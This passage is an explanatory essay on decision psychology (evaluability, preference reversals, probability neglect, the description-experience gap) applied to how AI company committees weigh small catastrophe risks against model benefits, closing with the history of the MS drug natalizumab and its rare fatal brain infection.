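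However, Kahneman and Sibony say in *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from the book *Noise*, that they designed the protocol mainly to reduce a different error: noise, the random scatter in people's judgments. Two reviewers with the same evidence may give different probabilities, and so may one reviewer on different days. Independent judgments help because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. But independent raters can easily share an attitude, so spillover could push every reviewer the same way, and averaging would not remove that error. The Swedes who rated only risk gave, on average, practically the same ratings as those who rated both, without any of them conferring.

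Kahneman and colleagues took inspiration for their protocol from hiring, where researchers have long studied unreliable judgment. An employer can eventually compare interview scores with how recruits performed. A company that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in 100,000 can't check its estimate against outcomes in this way, so success in hiring is only weak evidence that the protocol would make the estimate more accurate. The protocol may still make reviewers more consistent with one another.

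Experts have already estimated AI risks one by one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer over several rounds and usually see the group's earlier answers before revising their own. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, they distributed probability across different levels of harm in the next five years, under two scenarios, one of which assumes that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. This format requires experts to give a probability for the worst outcome, which a rating from 1 to 7 lets them avoid. But these experts work on AI and know its benefits, so asking about the risks separately doesn't ensure that they judge them without the benefits in mind.

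The reviewer who read about viruses on Monday and drugs on Tuesday could do something similar alone. She would write down and date her probability estimate on Monday, then change it on Tuesday only if she recorded a reason related to the harm itself. If the company later found that its reviewers' estimates tended to fall on Tuesdays without such reasons, the size of the drop would be a measure of spillover among its reviewers.

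## Experiments that showed options one at a time or side by side

A reviewer who writes down her probability estimate before reading about the benefits keeps them from influencing it, but she may still give the estimate too little weight when she decides. In the 1990s, Christopher Hsee of the University of Chicago ran experiments in which people were told an important number but mostly neglected it until they saw a second option. Because they had the correct number, any mistake they made was in how much weight they gave it.

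### Dictionaries, ice cream and dinnerware

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the undamaged dictionary tended to offer more. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.1), but the change in preference between the two ways of viewing was very clear (p < 0.001).

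Hsee found the same thing when students set salaries for a computer programmer. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a language called KY, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 on average and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced one $26,800 on average and the one with better grades $32,700. Those who had seen one candidate then rated how clearly they understood what each figure meant, from 1 to 4. The average rating was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience.

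A student could defend either choice in these cases, since a torn cover is a real defect. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) then tested pairs in which one option was simply better. He asked 69 students what they would pay for ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled, and the other heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Another 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 intact pieces. The larger set had the same 24 plus eight cups and eight saucers, but two of the cups and seven of the saucers were broken, leaving 31 usable pieces.

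| Option | Average offer, seen alone | Average offer, seen side by side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 oz of ice cream, underfilled cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream, overfilled cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware, 31 of 40 pieces intact | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 of 24 pieces intact | $32.69 | $29.70 |

Students who saw only one dinnerware set offered about $9 less for the larger set, although it had seven more pieces than the smaller one even without its broken pieces. Hsee points out that they did not knowingly prefer less, because they didn't know about the other option. They judged the ice cream against the size of its cup and the intact plates against the whole set. He expected people in the ice cream trade to do better, because they know what 8 ounces is worth.

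### How a comparison gives a number weight

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) explains why a number can be hard to judge on its own. Someone can understand exactly what it measures, and know that higher is better, without knowing whether a particular value is good. To judge that, they need a comparison, such as the average or the best and worst values. Without one, they will tend to rate any value as roughly neutral, so two groups who see very different values will give much the same rating.

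Researchers asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed at university, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The applicant had taken an unfamiliar exam, and each student saw one score for the applicant. Some students also learned the average score, others learned the best and worst scores, and the rest learned nothing about other people's scores.

| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
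| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who had no information about other scores rated the best possible result only 0.71 points above the worst, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who knew the average distinguished scores above it from scores below it, but made little distinction between scores on the same side of it. Those who knew the whole range told all four scores apart.

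Suppose an option also has a feature that anyone can judge, like a torn cover. When people see the option alone, the hard-to-judge number leaves them with a neutral impression whatever its value, so they judge the option by the easy feature. Seeing a second option lets them compare the numbers. They can tell that 70 programs is seven times as many as 10, even if they have no idea what is normal. The comparison adds little to the influence of the easy feature, which they could already judge. If the number matters enough to them, their preference reverses.

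Hsee's strongest evidence for this account comes from an experiment with CD players, in which he eliminated the reversal by telling students the usual range of distortion. One player held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. When students knew only that less distortion was better, those who saw one player offered $212 for the clearer-sounding one and $256 for the larger one. Those who saw both offered $228 for the clearer one and $204 for the larger. Hsee told other students that most players on the market had between 0.002% and 0.012% distortion. Students in this group who saw one player offered $222 for the clearer one and $177 for the larger, so they valued the clearer one more, as did the students who saw both.

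People who see only one quantity can almost ignore its size. Hsee and colleagues describe a survey in which separate groups said what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds a year from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If a committee treated probabilities of catastrophe this way, a hundredfold difference in risk would hardly affect its decision.

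### The replication

In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated the ice cream and dinnerware experiments with 403 people. They also repeated an experiment in which people imagined receiving either a $45 scarf, near the top of the shop's price range for scarves, or a $55 coat, near the bottom of its range for coats. People who imagined the scarf thought the giver was more generous.

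When people saw one option at a time, the lesser option did better in all three experiments. The difference was 0.99 standard deviations for the gifts (0.70 in the original experiment), 0.32 for the ice cream (originally 0.74) and 0.76 for the dinnerware (originally 0.97).

The side-by-side results were weaker. People who saw both ice creams favoured the larger serving by 0.33 standard deviations, and those who saw both dinnerware sets favoured the larger set by only 0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Hsee's original effects were 0.92 and 0.37, on a slightly different measure. In the psychology conference talk *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (SIPS, 2025), one of the replicators suggested that the evidence may not support the proposed mechanism.

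This matters for safety decisions because the case for showing options side by side depends on people giving the important number more weight when they can compare. The dinnerware may be a poor test, though, because some people may not want a box with nine broken pieces even when they can see that it also contains more good ones. That objection doesn't apply to the ice cream, and there people did prefer the larger serving, though less strongly than Hsee's students had.

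### Which feature changed its weight

Reversals also don't show how a comparison changes the weight people give each feature. When students who see both programmers prefer the experienced one, they may be giving experience more weight, grades less, or both. Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, point out that most earlier research could not distinguish these possibilities because its paired options differed on two features at once. They also distinguish evaluability from another possible explanation, justifiability, which concerns whether a person could defend relying on a feature.

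Hsee had suggested something similar in 1996. He thought that people are influenced more by considerations they can't justify when it is unclear what they ought to do, and that this is less clear when they see an option alone. He applied the idea to a study by Julie Irwin and colleagues. When people in that study considered each improvement separately, most would pay more to add a video recorder to their television than to improve the air in Denver. When asked to choose between the two, they overwhelmingly picked the cleaner air. Choosing the video recorder is hard to defend when the alternative is cleaner air for a whole city.

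The two explanations suggest different remedies for a committee that is neglecting a probability. If its members don't know whether one in 10,000 is high, telling them how it compares with other risks should help. If they know it is high but are carried away by an impressive demonstration, they may need to see a safer option, so that they have to defend turning it down. The CD player experiment supports the evaluability explanation in at least that case, because learning the range of distortion on the market didn't show students which features they could defend relying on.

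### Comparing job candidates

Justifiability could also explain why comparison helps in hiring. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, Van Geen and Bazerman (2016) asked people acting as employers to judge employees who had already done one round of a task. Each employer could choose an employee or take one assigned at random, and earned money based on that employee's performance in the second round. Men and women did about equally well, and first-round results predicted later performance equally well for both, so an employer who wanted to make money had no reason to consider gender.

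Employers who saw candidates together were more likely to judge them by individual performance, while those who saw one at a time relied more on group stereotypes. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that comparing candidates was the most profitable approach. The evaluability hypothesis also predicts the greater reliance on performance, because a score slightly below average is easier to judge beside a better one.

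Hsee and colleagues cite broader evidence that considering alternatives helps. Deborah Frisch and Steven Jones asked people to recall a decision that had turned out very well or very badly. The way people made the two kinds of decision differed most clearly in whether they had considered other courses of action. But people may remember a decision as hasty because it went wrong.

The employers also had a reliable number to go by, since first-round performance predicted second-round performance. Giving it more weight therefore improved their decisions. But a company's estimate of the chance of catastrophe might be off by a factor of ten, and a comparison would make people give more weight to the estimate whether or not it was accurate.

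### Differences that stop mattering

Comparison can also make people care about a difference they would not otherwise notice. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, asked 249 students to imagine trying to sell a book of their own poems on campus. Some students saw four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy each would make them, from 1 to 9. Others saw only one figure and said how they would feel.

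| Copies sold | Predicted happiness, figures seen together | Happiness, one figure seen alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the figures expected 240 sales to make them much happier than 80. Students who saw only one figure cared whether anyone had bought the book, but were about equally happy with any number of sales above zero. The students who compared figures also underestimated how much difference the first 80 sales would make. Hsee and Zhang use the term "distinction bias" for this exaggeration of differences in amount.

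One study found that seeing options side by side could lead people to choose badly for others. Students in China were told to make another student as happy as possible. They could assign that student to recall a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure with the larger chocolate. On a scale from −4 to +4, students who actually had that combination rated their experience −0.71 on average, while those who recalled a success with the small chocolate rated theirs 2.41. The size of the chocolate made no significant difference to how much these students enjoyed it.

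The replication evidence is mixed. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 people. They replicated the poem-book result. The other experiment tested how people feel after working through lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words. People who compared the lists did not consistently overestimate how much a longer list would change those feelings.

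Hsee and Zhang think the problem extends to policy, because policymakers compare options while the people affected usually live with only one. Sunstein also worries that comparison can draw attention to a difference that matters little in practice.

This is a weak objection to comparing probabilities of catastrophe, because lowering the chance from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 makes many deaths less likely even if nobody ever feels the difference. Hsee and colleagues themselves say their argument against comparison applies mainly when a decision is meant to give someone a good experience.

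The objection is stronger for some of the benefits. A programmer who has only used the weaker of two models may be content with it, while a committee that sees both sets of test scores may think the programmer is missing a great deal. Comparison could then make a restricted release look more harmful than it is. This isn't true of every benefit, since a patient who would have been cured by a drug that nobody developed has lost something whether or not they know it.

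### Two versions of a release proposal

Suppose a committee receives a proposal for the general release of an AI model. It describes a software migration finished in a day and drug design sped up tenfold, and puts the probability of catastrophe at one in 10,000. A second version of the proposal adds the option of restricting release to vetted users, as Anthropic has done with its Mythos models. This option has somewhat smaller benefits and a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe.

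With the illustrative values used earlier, general release gains nothing at these probabilities and restricted release gains 50, so the committee should choose restricted release.

Evaluability theory predicts that the members will give the probability less weight in the first version. They can easily imagine the benefits. They also know that a lower probability would be better, but they can't tell whether one in 10,000 is low for a decision like this. Their impression of it stays close to neutral, and they would have reacted much the same way to one in 100,000. They therefore base their decision on the benefits and lean towards approval.

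In the second version, members can see that one option is ten times as likely as the other to end in catastrophe, even if they don't know what level of risk is normal. They can also compare the benefits, but benefits already influence decisions when an option is shown alone, so the probability gains more influence from the comparison. Some members who would have approved general release in the first version should now prefer the restricted one.

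The theory predicts that general release will look better than restricted release when people see only one option, and that restricted release will gain when they see both. None of the experiments described here tested this. Researchers could test it by showing one group only the general release, another only the restricted release, and a third both. To be sure that the probability caused any difference, they would also need to vary it while keeping the benefits the same.

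The prediction might fail. Hsee and colleagues saw no reason to think that the chances of winning in ordinary gambles are especially hard to judge alone, although one in 10,000 is far smaller than those chances. Willemsen and Keren (2004), in *The role of negative features in joint and separate evaluation*, propose that bad features weigh more when people see an option alone. The committee might find any chance of catastrophe alarming, just as the students cared mainly about whether they had sold any poems at all. In that case the single proposal would worry them most, and the comparison might reassure them by making one in 100,000 look safe.

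The length of the list of benefits could matter too. In *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, Weaver and Garcia report four studies in which people judged a package of information by the average of its items when they saw it alone, and by the sum when they saw it beside another. If committees do the same, a company that adds minor conveniences to a list of cures would weaken its proposal when the committee sees it alone and strengthen it when the committee sees it beside a rival.

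Whoever drafts the proposal can exploit these effects by choosing which options to show. In a 1996 paper, Hsee advised manufacturers and job applicants to seek a direct comparison if they are better than their rivals on features that are hard to judge, and to avoid one if they are better on features that are easy to judge. By that logic, a team that wanted a general release would leave out the restricted option. It could also add a reckless third option with a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, which would make one in 10,000 look cautious. A comparison shows only which option is safer, and every option might exceed the company's risk ceiling.

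A committee with only one proposal could still ask for a range of risks to compare it with, such as the accident risks that regulators accept from chemical plants. The distortion range helped the CD buyers in the same way.

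## How people judge very small chances of disaster

A list of familiar risks may not help people judge a very small chance of disaster unless someone explains the comparisons well. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and compared that risk with others, such as the risk of a fatal car crash. Laypeople needed a good deal of context before they could tell safer plants from more dangerous ones.

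Sunstein (2002) reports in *Probability Neglect* that when different people considered different risks, the average insurance premium they would pay was the same for a risk of one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. In another comparison, it was about the same for one in 650, one in 6,300 and one in 68,000. Kunreuther and colleagues explain this by evaluability. They concluded that readers need comparison scenarios at different points on the probability scale that evoke their own sense of danger. Telling a committee what accident risk regulators accept from a chemical plant helps little if its members have no feeling for that number either.

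Even when people see several risks at once, they still often give too little weight to differences in probability. Sunstein cites a survey in which more than 40% of respondents would pay the same to reduce a risk of death despite a large difference in its probability. In another, people would pay only 20% more to cut the chance of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger cut prevents three times as many injuries.

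One person can sensibly treat a tiny risk as zero, because life is short and there are many such risks. Sunstein argues that a regulator can't do the same. A one in 500,000 chance of death is hardly worth an individual's attention, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 will die. A committee releasing an AI model to the public is in the regulator's position.

### Nothing, or far too much

People can misjudge a very small chance of loss in opposite directions, which an average doesn't show. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a 1% to 90% chance of losing $4. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The same split appeared when the loss was raised to $40, and it persisted over 50 rounds.

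Suppose half the people bid nothing for the insurance against a $40 loss and the other half bid 80 cents. The average bid would be 40 cents, exactly the expected loss, though nobody bid close to that amount.

This seems to persist even when the sums are larger. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an insurance experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities, in which many people would pay nothing and many others surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers gave a vague probability instead of an exact one, fewer people refused to pay and the others offered more. Nobody has an exact probability for an AI catastrophe, so on this evidence vagueness might make a committee more cautious. But people buying insurance expect to bear the loss themselves, while most of the harm from a catastrophic release would fall on outsiders.

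Researchers have suggested two reasons why people might bid nothing for insurance against an unlikely loss. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation it considers is that people refuse to protect themselves against anything less likely than some threshold. In *Neglecting Disaster*, Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) suggest that people may, more rationally, decide that finding out the true probability of a rare event isn't worth the effort.

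Firms can also ignore risks that seem very unlikely. According to *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012), before the 1984 chemical accident at Bhopal in India, companies in the industry thought such an accident so unlikely that they did not consider it. A rule that makes an AI company estimate a particular risk keeps the company from ignoring that risk, but it doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to put in the risk inventory.

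### The weighting curve and where its data stop

The best-known theory of how people treat small probabilities predicts only one of these mistakes. In prospect theory, a person choosing between gambles multiplies the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of its probability. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, used this formula for the weight w of a loss with probability p:

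w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

If the exponent were 1 instead of 0.69, the weight would equal the probability. The value 0.69 is the median estimate for 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, based on their many choices between gambles and sure amounts of money.

A loss with a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of about 0.0084, so it counts for about eight times as much as its probability warrants. The first step in calculating this weight is to raise the probability of the loss (0.001) and the probability of no loss (0.999) to the power 0.69, which gives about 0.00851 and 0.99931. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.69, is about 1.0114, and dividing 0.00851 by this gives the weight.

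| Probability of the loss | Weight from the formula | Weight divided by probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00035 | 35 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000072 | 72 |

Read literally, the table implies that committees will be far too cautious. In the earlier release example, the benefit was 100, and a one in 100,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 in a catastrophe gave an expected loss of 10. The formula's weight raises that expected loss to about 350, so the committee turns down a release that the simple rule would approve.

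But only the top row rests on data. The students never saw a probability below 1%, and Tversky and Kahneman recommend the formula as a good approximation only between 5% and 95%. Even at 1%, the ratio of the students' answers to the expected loss varied. The median student treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $3 for certain, or 1.5 times the expected loss, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as equivalent to losing $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss. Applying the formula to a one-in-a-million chance means extending the curve to a probability 10,000 times smaller than 1%.

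The curve may also have the wrong shape at very small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may greatly overweight such probabilities or ignore them completely. A smooth curve that rises steeply from zero can describe the people who bid too much for McClelland's insurance, but not those who bid nothing. In the example, where the right figure for the catastrophe is 10, one committee member might count it as 350 and another as zero. The second member would approve the release no matter how large the loss was.

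### Fear and hope

Which mistake people make may depend partly on how strongly they feel about the outcome. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people to imagine an experiment that might end in a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. Others imagined a possible $20 penalty instead.

| Bad outcome | Median payment to avoid a 1% chance | Median payment to avoid a 99% chance |
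| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The risk of a shock rose 99-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose by less than half. Sunstein calls this probability neglect, meaning that people concentrate on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. The difference between shocks and money may also arise because people can easily work out 99% of $20, while a shock has no price to take a percentage of.

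In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) kept the outcome the same and changed only its description. They asked law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk by removing arsenic from drinking water. Some students read only that the risk was of cancer, while others also read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful and ate away at the internal organs.

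Harvard students who read the plain description would pay an average of $241 to eliminate a one in 100,000 risk and $59 to eliminate a one in a million risk. With the gruesome description, the averages were $250 and $211. It hardly changed what students would pay to eliminate the larger risk, but more than tripled what they would pay to eliminate the smaller one. The groups were tiny, some with as few as 13 students, so these averages are very imprecise.

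Anger may have a similar effect. Sunstein and Zeckhauser also describe an experiment by Peter Sandman and colleagues on radiation from nuclear waste and from radon, a gas that seeps naturally into basements. People responded the same way to a one in 100,000 risk and a one in a million risk from nuclear waste, but they responded differently to those two risks from radon. A risk that a company creates by releasing an AI model is more like the waste than the radon. People outside the company might therefore react strongly to a published probability of catastrophe, whatever its size, while staff who don't feel that anger might react very little.

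Strong hopes can also make people neglect probability. Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people preferred a prize with little emotional appeal to a more exciting one when they were certain to get it, but preferred the exciting prize when the chance was small. Sunstein quotes a lottery player with a one in 76 million chance of winning: "It's just a number. I'll win." A remote chance of curing a terrible disease could have the same effect when listed in a benefit inventory. The committee would then overvalue the benefits even if nobody's estimate of the risk had changed.

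### A record without disasters

In all these experiments, people read or heard the probability. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared such choices with those of people who learned the odds from experience. People tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when they read about it, but to act as if they give it too little when they learn about it from experience. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) reviews the research that followed and describes the difference as systematic.

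In one demonstration, people chose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and taking a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 points, which has the same expected loss. They at first preferred the certain loss, but after fewer than five rounds of feedback they switched to the gamble, which had usually resulted in no loss.

Researchers disagree about why people underweight rare events when they learn about them from experience. Someone who samples a 1% risk 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing the bad outcome, so people may be responding sensibly to what they have seen. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that this sampling error is not the whole explanation. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, found the opposite pattern in two reanalyses and three new experiments once they controlled for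 sampling biases. The dispute matters less for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody has experienced one.

Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, call description and experience two powerful but imperfect teachers. A reviewer at an AI company gets a description of a risk when she reads its probability in the risk inventory. She may also have experience, having used the company's models every working day for years without anything terrible happening.

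Ten years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the annual risk is very small. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is either one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 a year, and considers the two equally likely. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0% if the higher figure is right and 99.9% if the lower one is. After ten such years, they should lower their confidence in the higher figure from 50% to about 49.8%. They would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to be reasonably sure (at the usual 95% level) that the annual chance was below one in 10,000.

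A clean record is much better evidence of safety when a danger strikes users one at a time. If a product killed one user in 1,000, the chance of no deaths among 10,000 users would be less than one in 20,000. But a disaster that hits everyone at once gives only one result per year, however many people use the product. An AI company also keeps replacing its models, so some of the years without a disaster come from systems that could not have caused one.

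Reading a benefit inventory can work like experience. Entries about code that a model has already migrated, or proteins it has already helped design, describe uses that didn't lead to disaster. After reading 50 of them, a reader may think disaster is unlikely, even though 50 safe uses provide almost no evidence about a one in 10,000 chance. This is a guess about how readers would respond, but it would explain spillover without assuming that the inventory makes them feel good about AI in general.

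### A lower number, or no number at all

Listing benefits beside a very small chance of disaster might lower everyone's estimate of that chance a little, or it might lead some people to stop considering the danger at all.

Suppose two companies each have ten reviewers, who all put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 (0.0001) and then read a long list of benefits. At the first company, all ten cut their estimates by a fifth. At the second, eight keep their estimates and two drop to zero. The average estimate is 0.00008 at both. With the values used earlier, a restricted release is better than a general one whenever the probability is above about 0.000044, so all ten reviewers at the first company should still choose the restricted release. At the second, two reviewers see no reason for any restriction. Telling them that the catastrophe would be ten times worse than they thought won't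 change that, because they would still calculate an expected harm of zero.

The rating experiments can't tell us which of these happens, because their participants did not give probabilities.

Sunstein thinks that talking about benefits can get people to stop dwelling on a remote danger. He suggests that quoting the odds may not calm fears about a very unlikely harm, and that a government may do better to change the subject or stress the social value of running the risk. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush presented flying as patriotic rather than emphasizing how unlikely another attack was. Sunstein also cites evidence from Alhakami and Slovic that discussing a small risk makes people more worried about it, even when most of the discussion is reassuring. He means his advice for cases where the public is too frightened, but a company could use it equally well to calm staff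 who were worried for good reason.

Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, tested how people weigh gains against tiny chances of losing everything. They gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per 1,000, and asked them to choose between two gambles. The riskier gamble offered larger gains. For one group, only the riskier gamble could lose them all their points, with a chance of roughly one in 1,000. For the other group, both gambles could, with a chance of 15 in 10,000 for the riskier one and one in 10,000 for the other.

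When one gamble carried no danger, about 56% of people chose it, judging by the published test statistic. When both were dangerous, about 69% chose the riskier one, even though its chance of ruin was 15 times as high. Perfors and Van Dam suggest that people noticed whether there was a danger but treated the two small probabilities as the same, so they chose based on the gains.

The riskier gamble was a reasonable choice for people with fewer than 5,000 points, because they had less to lose and it therefore had the higher expected value for them. But people with 7,000 points chose it about as often as people with 3,000. In a second experiment, with 485 people and probabilities ten times larger, the safer gamble was clearly better for everyone, but a small majority still chose the riskier one when both gambles could ruin them.

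This suggests that showing a committee two options may not make it attend to the probabilities. General and restricted release would both carry some chance of catastrophe, so members might treat the chances as equal and pick the option with the greater benefits. Adding a third option that avoids the danger, such as not releasing the model yet, could make the risk affect their choice again. Perfors and Van Dam suggest the reverse tactic for vaccination. They think stressing that every choice carries some risk might make people act on the benefits. Someone arguing for a release could use the same tactic by pointing out that delay is dangerous too.

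They also asked people to set a policy for 2,000 rounds. If the chance of being wiped out is 15 in 10,000 each round, the chance of it happening at least once is about 95%, compared with 18% if the chance is 1 in 10,000 each round. In the first experiment, some people chose a single gamble for all the rounds. Among those who did so when both gambles were dangerous, a slight majority still picked the riskier one. Companies release models repeatedly, so a chance that seems too small to matter for one release can become large over many.

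The experiment does not settle whether knowing about benefits changes how people judge very small risks. Participants knew the probabilities and did not estimate them, and the researchers did not vary the gains separately from the risks. The stakes were also small, with bonuses of at most $2.58. None of the experiments described here varied both what people knew about benefits and the size of a very small probability, then asked for a numerical estimate.

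An experiment could test whether reading about benefits lowers people's estimates of a small risk or makes them ignore it. It would have to give people evidence about a danger without stating its probability, since they could repeat a number they had just read. The evidence would support a probability of about one in 1,000 for some people and about one in 100,000 for others. Half of each group would also read about benefits that have no bearing on the danger. Everyone would then fill in the blank in "one in ___", or answer zero, and say how much they would pay for a safeguard. If benefits lower estimates generally, most answers should be lower among those who read about them. If benefits make people ignore the risk, more of those readers should answer zero, or give a sensible probability but offer nothing for the safeguard.

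That last group would be the hardest for a company to notice. A reviewer who recorded and dated her risk estimate on Monday could leave it unchanged on Tuesday but stop taking it into account. That would be a mistake in weighing the risk rather than spillover. To check for it, the company could ask how much benefit she would give up for a safeguard that removed the danger entirely. If she estimated a one in 10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 units of benefit, she should be willing to give up as many as 100. If her answer is close to zero, she is no longer using her own estimate.

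## Natalizumab, a drug withdrawn for a rare fatal infection and then returned

In March 2006, a committee of medical advisers in the United States had to recommend whether natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis (MS), should go back on sale. The drug worked unusually well, but three people who took it had developed a brain infection that usually kills. The danger was real, unlike the imaginary or distant ones that most people judged in the experiments described so far.

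MS damages the brain and spinal cord, often in young adults. Most patients at first have relapses (attacks of symptoms followed by some recovery), and many later decline steadily. Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, is an antibody that patients receive by infusion every four weeks. It may work by keeping inflammatory white blood cells out of the brain, but interfering with the immune system can also allow infections to develop.

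### Approval on one year of evidence

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved natalizumab for multiple sclerosis (MS) on 23 November 2004, while the two main trials were still running. After a year, patients taking natalizumab alone had 0.25 relapses a year, against 0.74 for those on a placebo. According to the FDA's *Natalizumab (Tysabri) for Multiple Sclerosis* (2006), a briefing document for the committee, this was about twice the effect of the usual first treatments. The makers of earlier MS drugs had needed to show a benefit at two years. The FDA accepted one-year results for natalizumab, partly because the effect was so large and partly because it also helped people who kept relapsing on another drug.

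In February 2005 the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, told the FDA that two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection with no effective treatment at the time. The JC virus, which causes PML, infects most people in childhood without their noticing. If their immune system later weakens, the virus can reactivate and destroy the brain's white matter. One patient, a 46-year-old woman, died after 37 infusions of natalizumab. The other, a man of the same age, survived with severe disabilities. Both had also been taking Avonex, an interferon that many MS patients use.

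Biogen Idec withdrew natalizumab on 28 February. About 7,000 patients had by then received up to three doses outside the trials.

The company reviewed its trial patients and identified a third case. A 60-year-old man with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, had died in December 2003 of what his doctors took for a brain tumour. When the company re-examined the tissue, it found PML. So a fatal case was already in the trial records, under the wrong diagnosis, when the FDA judged the drug's safety.

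The large benefit had therefore affected what the FDA knew about the risk, even if no one underrated the available evidence, because it shortened the time in which someone could discover the harm. If the FDA had waited for the two-year results, which Biogen Idec submitted in September 2005, it would very probably have learned of PML before the drug went on sale. Approving early can still be reasonable, since waiting leaves patients without a better treatment, and a longer wait would not have guaranteed discovery. The original application covered 1,617 MS patients who had taken natalizumab, and a group of that size has about a one in five chance of including no cases of a harm that affects one in 1,000 patients.

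### Looking for cases nobody had noticed

Researchers then invited everyone who had taken natalizumab in the main recent trials for tests. According to the US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006), 3,116 people took part. Doctors took their histories, examined them and scanned their brains, and laboratories tested some patients' spinal fluid for the virus. A committee of three independent experts reviewed 44 suspicious cases and found no new PML. Company staff could attend the committee's meetings but had no vote and had to leave for closed sessions.

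That left the three known cases of PML, or about one per 1,000 patients. The patients had taken the drug for an average of 17.9 months. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. Eugene Major, who chaired the expert committee, warned that patients might still develop PML later and that nobody knew the risk of longer treatment.

The evidence on benefits had grown too, because the trials had now run for two years.

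| Result over two years | Natalizumab alone | Placebo | Natalizumab with Avonex | Placebo with Avonex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relapses per patient per year | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Patients whose disability worsened | 17% | 29% | 23% | 29% |

FDA staff found the evidence on relapses compelling in both trials. They thought the effect on disability was modest, and of only marginal statistical significance in the trial that combined the drug with Avonex.

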